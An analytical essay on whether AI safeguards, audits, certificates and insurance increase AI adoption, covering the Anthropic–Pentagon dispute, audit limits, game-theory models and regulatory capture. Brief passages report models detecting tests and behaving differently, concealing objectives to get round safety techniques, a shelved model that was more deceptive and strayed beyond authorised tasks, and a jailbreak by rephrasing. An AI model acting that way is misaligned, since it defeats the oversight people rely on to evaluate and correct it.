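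Days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, apparently because it believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. To be sure of complying, the company disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for everyone. Fortune (2026) cited media reports that Amazon's researchers had got information about software weaknesses out of Fable 5 just by rephrasing a question. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without special tricks. The government later lifted the order.

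If Anthropic was right, the order reduced the use of a model with safeguards while less protected rivals stayed on sale. If the government was right, stronger safeguards would have kept the model available. Either way, officials' judgement caused the loss, not customers' fears. Fortune also raised the possibility that foreign customers would turn to AI from their own countries, which would shift sales from some sellers to others.

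OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet company standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It had paused some training work over safety concerns in August, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

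This safeguard caused a delay, though perhaps of only a month or so. Customers could go on using earlier OpenAI models, so the loss of use was probably small. A visible refusal might even have helped OpenAI later, since a seller that sometimes rejects its own products gives buyers some reason to trust the ones it releases. The seal company TRUSTe almost never expelled a member, so it gave buyers no such reason. But OpenAI judged its own model, and buyers could not see how close other models had come to failing.

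### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost the Pentagon, a very large customer, over its limits on military use, though those limits may have won it many smaller customers. The company did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it permit "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused.

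The government did much more than end a contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

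That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. People on social media urged each other to cancel ChatGPT, and some posted guides to moving their accounts to Claude. But Claude had been rising before the dispute, because Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February had mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

| Period | Claude's rank in Apple's App Store |
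|---|---|
| Before the Super Bowl advertisements | 42nd |
| After the advertisements | Top 10 |
| Weekend after the break with the Pentagon | 1st |

Most of the climb therefore came before the public fight. The last few places may have required far more downloads than the first thirty, since the most popular apps are usually well ahead of the rest, but rankings don't show how many. On Google's app store, Claude was only fifth the following Monday, and ChatGPT was second.

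Anthropic's other figures do not separate the two causes either, because they cover the weeks after the advertisements as well as the dispute. Active free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many different models, tracks use instead of downloads. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that one of Anthropic's models ranked fifth there in February. The dispute began to dominate the news only at the end of that month, so the ranking is weak evidence of its effect.

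Even if the dispute did cause the final jump, it would be weak evidence that safeguards spread AI. Many of the new users were leaving ChatGPT, which is business stealing and does not add to the number of AI users. Limits on weapons and surveillance also do not make Claude safer for someone who uses it to plan meals. New users may have wanted to support a company that stood up to the government, or to punish the one that took its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's agreement included the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded. If he was right, the two companies' safeguards hardly differed, and users were responding to the politics. Downloads are also free, and Axios called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

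A controlled comparison would follow people who had never used a chatbot and count how many started in the weeks after the dispute, compared with the same weeks in a country where the dispute got little attention. App store rankings are not a substitute, because they don't distinguish people switching from ChatGPT from people trying AI for the first time.

The losses are also uncertain. The contract's full value was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The designation could do more damage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect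 themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not proof that customers have left.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

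## What an AI certificate can verify, and whose risk it covers

A certificate for AI could cover the risk to customers or the risk to other people. Anthropic's reputation for reliability appeals to customers worried about their own losses, while its limits on surveillance and weapons protect people who never buy its products. Auditors would have trouble certifying reliability because it is hard to predict how an AI system will behave, and buyers have little reason to pay for a certificate that protects strangers.

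### Why AI is harder to certify than a drug or a data centre

The FDA approves a pill for a named disease, and the pill on sale has the same chemistry as the one in the trial. A data centre changes slowly enough that a yearly check of its encryption and staff access remains roughly accurate. But AI developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software, and users keep finding new uses for them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

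One model also serves so many purposes that no test can cover them all. Suppose an auditor gives a system 3,000 tasks and finds no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, because a system that bad would get through 3,000 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. At a million uses a day, that would mean 1,000 serious failures daily. This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that they often don't, because most evaluations examine a model in isolation, without considering who will use it, for what purpose and under whose supervision.

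Unlike a drug, an AI model may also be able to tell that it is in a trial. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that the most capable models are getting better at detecting tests and adjusting their behaviour, and that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, no longer considers testing before release sufficient on its own. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

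In the worked example in the first section, a strict test let through 30 of 300 bad products, and a certified product was good with probability 0.96. If a third of the bad systems recognised the test and behaved well during it, 120 of the 300 would pass and the probability would fall to 0.85. If all of them did, it would fall to 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 for an untested product.

### What the existing schemes check

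ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, avoids most of these problems because it certifies an organisation's procedures. An auditor checks that the organisation has people, processes and controls for handling AI risks. A company could pass and still release a poor model if it followed its procedures.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten standards, laws, benchmarks and labels on how well they would help someone judge an AI system. The ratings are their own judgements. Four of the ten show the range:

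| Scheme | Evidence of real-world impact | Independent assurance | Usable signal for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| HELM Safety, a set of benchmark tests | None | Partial | None |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |

Of the ten certificates, only the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss one that Scharowski and colleagues tested on the public, received a strong rating as a signal to buyers. None of the ten requires proof that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve.

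AIUC-1, a newer standard developed by a start-up called the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers the security and reliability of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as changing a company's code. The standard is backed by insurance, and the price of that insurance reflects the risk of data leaks, invented answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's restrictions (Neely, *AIUC $40m*, 2026). In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 reports, launched a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Business risk is narrower than safety because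 it leaves out harm to outsiders unless that harm leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers for the company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies at the frontier of AI development. The auditors would see confidential information and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They would also examine models used only inside the company, since these can cause harm too. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

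The proposal deals with frequent updates by making findings expire. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer held. A major release or serious incident would prompt a new review, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest. The audited company would normally pay the auditor, as TRUSTe's members paid TRUSTe, so Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to audit the auditors and rules against shopping for a lenient one.

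### A signal that buyers may ignore

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification by treating AI as a market for lemons. A company that spends heavily on safety cannot prove that it differs from one that only claims to, so it cannot charge more. Publishing its test results may even hurt it, because plaintiffs and competitors can use the weaknesses it discloses. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An independent certificate would let outsiders compare companies without seeing all their confidential evidence.

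They admit, however, that certification may change little if buyers do not care enough about it, because many purchases depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. They propose building certificates into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing, which is how SOC 2 reports became almost compulsory.

This would make certificates matter, but as with FedRAMP, sales that depend on a buyer's requirement do not necessarily increase total use. The case for using certificates to spread AI is stronger for buyers who are already holding back because they cannot judge the product, such as the British doctors Parker mentioned.

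### When regulators have a reason to enforce

A certificate is also worth little if the people behind it have no reason to do their job. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model this as a game between three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay the cost of enforcing the rules. Users get the full benefit from a safe system and some fraction of it from an unsafe one, and that fraction is negative if the unsafe system does more harm than good. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI, and those that enforce the rules punish unsafe developers. Members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing better, so no one in the model needs to be fully rational.

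In the basic version, regulators get the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so enforcing only costs them money and they stop. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, and users adopt AI only if even unsafe AI is worth using. Heavier penalties make no difference, because no regulator imposes them.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps, but in some simulations it produces a cycle. In these simulations, being safe lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, and being caught unsafe lowers it by 1.5. Enforcing lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5, and catching an unsafe developer brings a net reward of 1.5. When everyone uses AI, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers are safe, regulators catch too few offenders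 to make enforcing worthwhile, so they stop, and unsafe developers return.

In the third version, users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses its funding, which is worth 4 in the simulations. If enforcement costs 0.5, regulators have a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer is safe, and the game can settle into safe development and full trust. If it costs 5, the funding doesn't cover it, and safety is no longer assured. When unsafe AI would still benefit users, adoption can even fall below the level in the version with less careful users, because careful users wait for regulators to start enforcing.

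In this model, safety rules increase adoption when unsafe AI would harm its users, enforcement is cheap and users can tell which regulators enforce the rules. The last condition is hard to meet. Online shoppers could not tell TRUSTe's checks from BBBOnLine's, and most Australians know of no AI rules at all. The model assumes that regulators earn more when the technology spreads. This fits private certifiers better than government regulators, who are usually paid whether or not people buy the product. Alalawi and colleagues also leave out competition between countries and the pressure on developers to release models before their rivals do.

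Another game-theory model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), treats trust as checking a company's behaviour less often. In the model, users who trust completely let AI companies shift more and more risk onto them, so users benefit from continuing to check. A certificate that persuaded people to stop checking could therefore raise adoption while exposing them to more risk.

### Winning users with the wrong audit

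In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) takes the audit as given and asks whether people would choose an audited AI. The model is an allegory about a village with two genies. One aims only to make villagers feel that it has granted their wishes. The other weighs the harm each wish would do and sometimes changes or refuses it. Villagers can tell afterwards when a wish went wrong, they talk to each other, and the village never forgets a harm. The village's shared resources are running out.

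Which genie the village ends up with depends on how many villagers use the audited one. Below a certain share, the village drifts back to the other genie, and above it the audited genie almost always takes over. The audited genie can win even if it is slightly less useful to each villager, but only if gossip hurts the other genie's reputation much more than ignorance holds back the audited genie's. Bad experiences must also become common knowledge before the resources run out.

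If AI markets worked like this, a procurement rule that pushed an audited product past the tipping point could have a lasting effect. But every villager in the model uses one genie or the other, so we can use it to study market share but not whether audits make more people use AI.

The audit can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the villagers tell the genie that they care most about honesty. It refuses dishonest wishes but grants a greedy one, which delights the villager who made it and harms the rest of the village much later. The audited genie can then win the whole market while making the village worse off, though only if it is substantially more useful to each villager than its rival. Once everyone uses it, the villagers have nothing to compare it with, so nothing in the model corrects the mistake.

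### Who pays to protect strangers

Real buyers can make the same mistake as the villagers even when the audit is accurate. Suppose a business could add either of two safeguards to its AI system, each costing 10. One would reduce its own expected losses from leaks and errors by 15, and the other would reduce outsiders' expected losses by 15. Society gains 5 from each, but a business that considers only its own gains and losses buys the first and refuses the second. Anthropic's customers reacted similarly to its first data-retention rule.

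Companies may invest too little even in safeguards that benefit paying customers. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use the same language model for customer service. If the chatbot gave a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, it would damage the agency's reputation, so the agencies pay for extra safety training. They generally spend more than would maximize their combined profits, because part of what each one gains comes at the expense of the others.

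The company that makes the underlying model has the opposite problem. Its safety training helps every agency, but the company must negotiate fees with each one and receives only part of the benefit. If extra training were worth 10 to each of ten agencies and the company could collect 40% of that, it would earn 40, so it would refuse to spend 60 on training worth 100. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the company could help close this gap, and that fines for accidents would also raise spending on safety but cut profits.

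In the main version of this model, only the agencies pay for accidents, and the welfare measure excludes harm to their customers. Underinvestment can therefore occur even when every loss falls on a business that is paying for the AI. The AI's maker has even less reason to protect strangers who pay nothing, unless the law makes it liable.

### When slower adoption is better

People whom a technology might harm could prefer it to spread slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happened, some industries would be unable to stop using the technology. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

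Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster will ever happen. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming, so waiting provides information. In the main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it happens after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology when it happens could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output.

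Companies adopt too fast because they count only part of the damage. In one illustration, a company whose industry would suffer damage of four times its output behaves as if the figure were two. The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formulas to a technology that improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Industries that should be using the technology | Industries using it if companies decide |
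|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when the possible damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when someone misuses it, and the benefits lost to a delay are small compared with the large gains still to come. Full adoption should take about 40 years with the 0.6-point advantage, but almost 60 with a 1.8-point advantage. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

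The government could correct companies' choices by taxing each industry for the damage its companies ignore. A single tax rate would slow adoption in every industry but would not change which industries went first. The order matters because the most dangerous uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. As an alternative to taxes, they propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries use the technology freely and high-risk ones must wait. They prove that, in their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

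The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values of their parameters are highly uncertain. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody has a reason to adopt it at once. AI has already spread much faster than the technology in the example. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn about the danger by using it, some early adoption may be worth the risk.

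They also note that faster adoption could become the better choice if regulation or something else prevented misuse. Society might therefore want AI to spread faster once good safeguards exist, but this does not show that people would then use it more. In this model, a certificate that only reassured buyers about their own losses would do harm by speeding up adoption that is already too fast.

### Accidents that hurt the whole industry

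The usual reply is that AI companies have a selfish reason to protect strangers, because one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for decades after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, although orders had already collapsed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to social media, where years of harm reduced public trust until Australia barred under-16s and Britain decided to do the same. There, the industry lost users because governments intervened, not because users chose to leave.

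Companies have a reason to prevent an AI disaster that would reduce profits across the industry, but each bears only part of the loss. Suppose a disaster would cost the industry $100 billion in future profits, and a company with a quarter of the market would lose $25 billion. A safeguard that cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point would save the industry $1 billion on average but save that company only $250 million, so the company would refuse to pay $400 million for it. The industry should want a binding rule, since each company would then know that its competitors were paying too.

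The loss may also fall mostly on the company responsible. Waymo kept growing after Cruise's accident, so a careful company may gain when a careless one fails. This gives each company more reason to avoid its own accidents but less reason to support rules for everyone. In both cases, companies fear losing business, and that loss may be much smaller than the harm to the victims. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra.

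### Insurance as a test of credibility

An insurer's judgement of AI safety is more credible than most because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. Insurers can profitably charge less to cover certified agents if those agents cause fewer losses, but they will lose money on the discount if they don't. Liability insurance can also make companies take account of harm to others, because when the law lets victims sue, the cost of harming them becomes part of the premium.

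So far, many insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading in the United States through general liability policies, which pay when outsiders sue a business over injury or damage, and professional liability policies, which pay when clients sue over mistakes. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, also found growing interest in exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August 2026. No insurer offered a replacement through the ordinary state-regulated market.

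Other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market without a clear standard, where silent wording could lead to disputes over claims. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports her view that most companies have not bought AI insurance and that many have lost existing cover without realising it.

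Companies have kept adopting AI while insurers have been withdrawing cover, which counts against one popular argument for AI certificates. AIUC raised $40 million on the premise that lack of trust is what holds AI back, and Neely concludes that nobody can use an agent that nobody will insure. Some of the companies adopting AI presumably do not know that they are uninsured, and they might be more cautious if they did. Others may have decided that the benefits are worth the risk.

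Insurers may exclude AI because they lack the data to set a price or because they worry about many customers making claims at once, so an exclusion does not prove that AI is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw hits them all in one year out of 100, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion that year. Certifying each company's system would do little to reduce this risk, because it comes from the model they share.

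Policies that cover leaks and errors can therefore test whether a certificate protects the buyer, provided that whoever sets the standard also loses money on claims. They are a much weaker test of protection against disasters. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at AIUC, want governments to decide soon whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers those risks. Such a rule would add the cost of some harm to outsiders to the price of AI. But insurers pay only up to a policy's limit, so developers would still have little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what their insurance and assets could cover.

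## Who makes the claim and what they gain

An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, but most people who argue about safeguards and adoption lose nothing if they are wrong, and many gain when others believe them. Their claims may still be true, since the people who know a subject best often earn their living from it, but there is reason to ask for independent evidence when the person making a claim benefits from it.

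### The speakers and their interests

Anthropic has the clearest commercial interest in the claim, because it charges more than most rivals and presents safety as one reason to pay. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, told a conference in September 2026 that it helps businesses "to know what the rules of the road are", as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Dario Amodei makes a narrower claim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in it. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers, which is a weaker claim than he makes about recruits, even though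 he has a strong commercial reason to say that buyers reward safety.

Firms that test, certify or insure AI earn money when buyers want proof that it is safe. Accenture, a consulting company, can earn money both from this work and from helping businesses and governments install AI. In September 2026 it agreed to supply evaluators who will work inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture therefore has an incentive to find enough problems to justify its evaluators' fees, but none so serious that its other clients stop buying AI.

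Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of America's National Security Agency, presents the buyers' view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. He reports that executives at the think tank's meetings wanted assurance that AI is reliable, secure and controllable, and thought this would help in "breaking down barriers to AI deployment". Like the survey answers, this is a stated preference. Nguyen wants Congress to authorise an industry body with power to enforce standards, and the claim that safety requirements speed up adoption helps his case. He also acknowledges that AI companies have often paid the same reviewers they now call independent, and have hired away their staff with better pay. He proposes that the companies fund a non-profit body, which would then pay the evaluators.

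Campaigners for regulation mostly want rules because they fear harm, and would presumably want them even if adoption fell. The claim helps them answer the objection that rules slow growth. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Safe AI Campaign, both of which want stronger rules, produced some of the most quoted surveys. Other campaigners don't rely on the claim. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have proposed a law to pause the most advanced AI development, do not say it would spread AI faster.

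A minister who says that safety and growth go together avoids choosing between them. In Australia, Andrew Charlton made this claim while explaining why the government would not create a new AI authority, so ministers can also use it to defend a decision not to regulate.

Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips that most AI developers use, and a rule that slowed development would probably reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in September 2026, "We don't need new laws or regulations", as Martin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*. Huang thinks companies should decide for themselves when to release a model, and should pause if they lose confidence in it. Altman said at the same event that "the world should trust that we are going to do the right thing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,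 then wrote, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind."

Huang and Zuckerberg agree with much of what supporters of regulation say. Huang rejects the "false choice" between speed and safety, and Zuckerberg expects careless companies to lose. But if safety were always profitable, companies would provide it without a law. Supporters of a law therefore need a stronger argument than profitability, such as benefits spread across the whole industry or harm to people who are not customers.

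### Why a company might want a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation. A government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler concluded that regulation of an industry is usually "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists call this regulatory capture.

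Who lobbies over a rule depends on how its gains and losses are spread. Suppose a rule costs 50 million buyers $2 each and gives five companies $16 million each. The buyers lose $100 million and the companies gain only $80 million, but each buyer has little reason to fight over $2, while each company has good reason to pay lobbyists. Stigler looked for this pattern in the limits that American states set on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks. They also tended to do so where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete, which gave the railways less reason to object.

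In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the American government, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle's story suggests looking at the details of a rule, because a ban on Sunday sales suits bootleggers much better than a ban on Sunday drinking. It does not imply that the Baptists were insincere or wrong about drink.

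Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule costs every company $10 million a year. A large company that sells 100 million units pays 10 cents a unit, and a small one that sells 2 million pays $5. If the market price rises by $1 and neither loses customers, the large company gains $90 million and the small one loses $8 million. The large company can gain this way without driving anyone out of business or selling at a loss.

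In this theory, the large company gains because the price goes up, and a higher price without extra confidence means fewer buyers. If a safeguard mainly burdens competitors, total use should therefore fall while the leader's share grows, whereas total use should rise if the safeguard works by removing doubt. The leader's sales aren't enough to tell which happened, because a trusted leader may gain in both cases. Google's gain after the GDPR, for example, could have come from greater trust or from competitors finding it harder to afford compliance.

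### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, compared AI models to mysterious and sometimes frightening creatures. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a cynical attempt at "regulatory capture". According to Kahn, Sacks thought Anthropic was playing up threats to win support for rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors. Sacks is also a prominent venture investor, and such investors own shares in the start-ups that new rules might burden. In September 2026 he called talk of human extinction a "hoax".

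Anthropic had endorsed a new California law that requires developers of powerful models to disclose what they do to prevent catastrophes. Amodei answered Sacks in a public statement that month. He said the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a different law in every state.

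The exemption is a good answer to the concern about small start-ups, but a company just above the revenue threshold still bears a heavier burden, relative to its size, than Anthropic does. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.03% for Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's extra cost was probably lower still, because it already published much of what the law requires. But the law calls for disclosure, not expensive tests or a licence, and even a cost of 4% of revenue is unlikely to have kept out many competitors when training a model can cost far more.

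Limits on selling advanced chips to China fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better, because they directly restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic supports the limits, while Nvidia, which loses sales because of them, has clashed with Anthropic over the issue. Each company's view of national security matches its commercial interest, so neither's word should settle the national security question.

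Capture also requires a friendly regulator. Anthropic's views on safety made it enemies in the White House, and by early 2026 it had lost a government contract over its dispute with the Pentagon. This counts against the idea that Anthropic was seeking favours, although a company can quarrel with the federal government while it seeks rules from a state. Nobody outside Anthropic can test the part of Sacks's charge about motive. Outsiders can test whether the risks are real and how much the rules cost competitors, and those answers matter more for deciding whether a rule is good.

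### Europe's case for the AI Act, and for delaying it

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, Margrethe Vestager, its vice-president for digital policy, said, "Trust is a must, not a nice to have." The first article of the Act, which became law in August 2024, names the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of its purposes. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, and puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and show that they comply before selling them.

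The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital law, which it said would help innovation and the use of AI. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026, aiming to change the law before the August deadline. Under that agreement, the rules apply from December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025.

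The Commission's two arguments can both be right. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Without standards, companies that have to comply face costs and legal doubt but can't get a certificate that buyers would recognise. The German developers who withdrew apps because they found the GDPR unclear had a similar problem. A rule could therefore slow adoption if it came before the standards were ready and speed it up if it came afterwards.

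But if officials expect both a strict law and its postponement to increase uptake, no uptake figure can prove them wrong. To fix this, the Commission could predict how much the use of AI in hiring, for example, will grow after December 2027, compared with uses the high-risk rules don't cover and with hiring outside the EU. The EU already measures how many companies use AI each year. Until the rules apply, the evidence for the AI Act's effect on uptake consists of forecasts and surveys.

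### Four checks on a speaker

Four questions help to tell evidence from rhetoric: whether the speaker lets outsiders verify the safeguard, names evidence that would count against the claim, pays for the safeguard, and keeps it even when it reduces sales. These checks work like the expensive labels on Bai's watermelons, because they are much easier for an honest speaker to pass than for one who is bluffing. They only test sincerity, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong about what speeds up adoption.

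Three recent commitments by AI companies do unevenly on these checks:

| Check | Anthropic's pause commitment, after the 2026 change | Amodei's September 2026 essay | White House Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Expert review in some cases | Evaluators work inside Anthropic, which can redact their reports | Companies hire auditors, with no date for results |
| Evidence that would count against it | Anthropic removed the condition for a pause | Reasons for slowing down, but no threshold for stopping | None |
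| Cost to the speaker | Lower than before | Some now, more if others join | Small, with no penalty |
| Kept when it costs sales | No | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### The pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. It also reserved the right to revise this commitment if other developers did not follow. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary from 2026, recounts the policy's history. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's rating from "moderate" to "weak". On 24 February 2026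 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It now publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts review in certain cases.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the most careful company stopped, less careful ones would lead. GovAI, a research institute, largely accepted this reasoning. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and thought an honest statement was better than a promise the company would not keep. It also warned that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might copy the retreat.

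Kaplan's defence is relevant to whether safeguards speed up adoption. If a promise to pause attracted enough customers, Anthropic could have kept it and profited, but he assumed that an actual pause would make the company lose its position. This admission is more persuasive than most statements on the subject because it goes against the company's usual sales message. It also fits how customers reacted to Anthropic's data-retention rule.

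The change does badly on the checks for cost and for keeping a safeguard when it hurts sales. It does better on outside review, because later versions of the policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board. But reviewing a report on a finished model is a much weaker safeguard than stopping the next model.

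*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another critical commentary, points out that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the commitment and at $380 billion when it dropped it. The commentary does not claim a causal link, and the comparison cannot establish one, because competition also became much fiercer in those years. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would slow down if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. The commentary objects that this condition may never be met, so Anthropic may never have to slow down.

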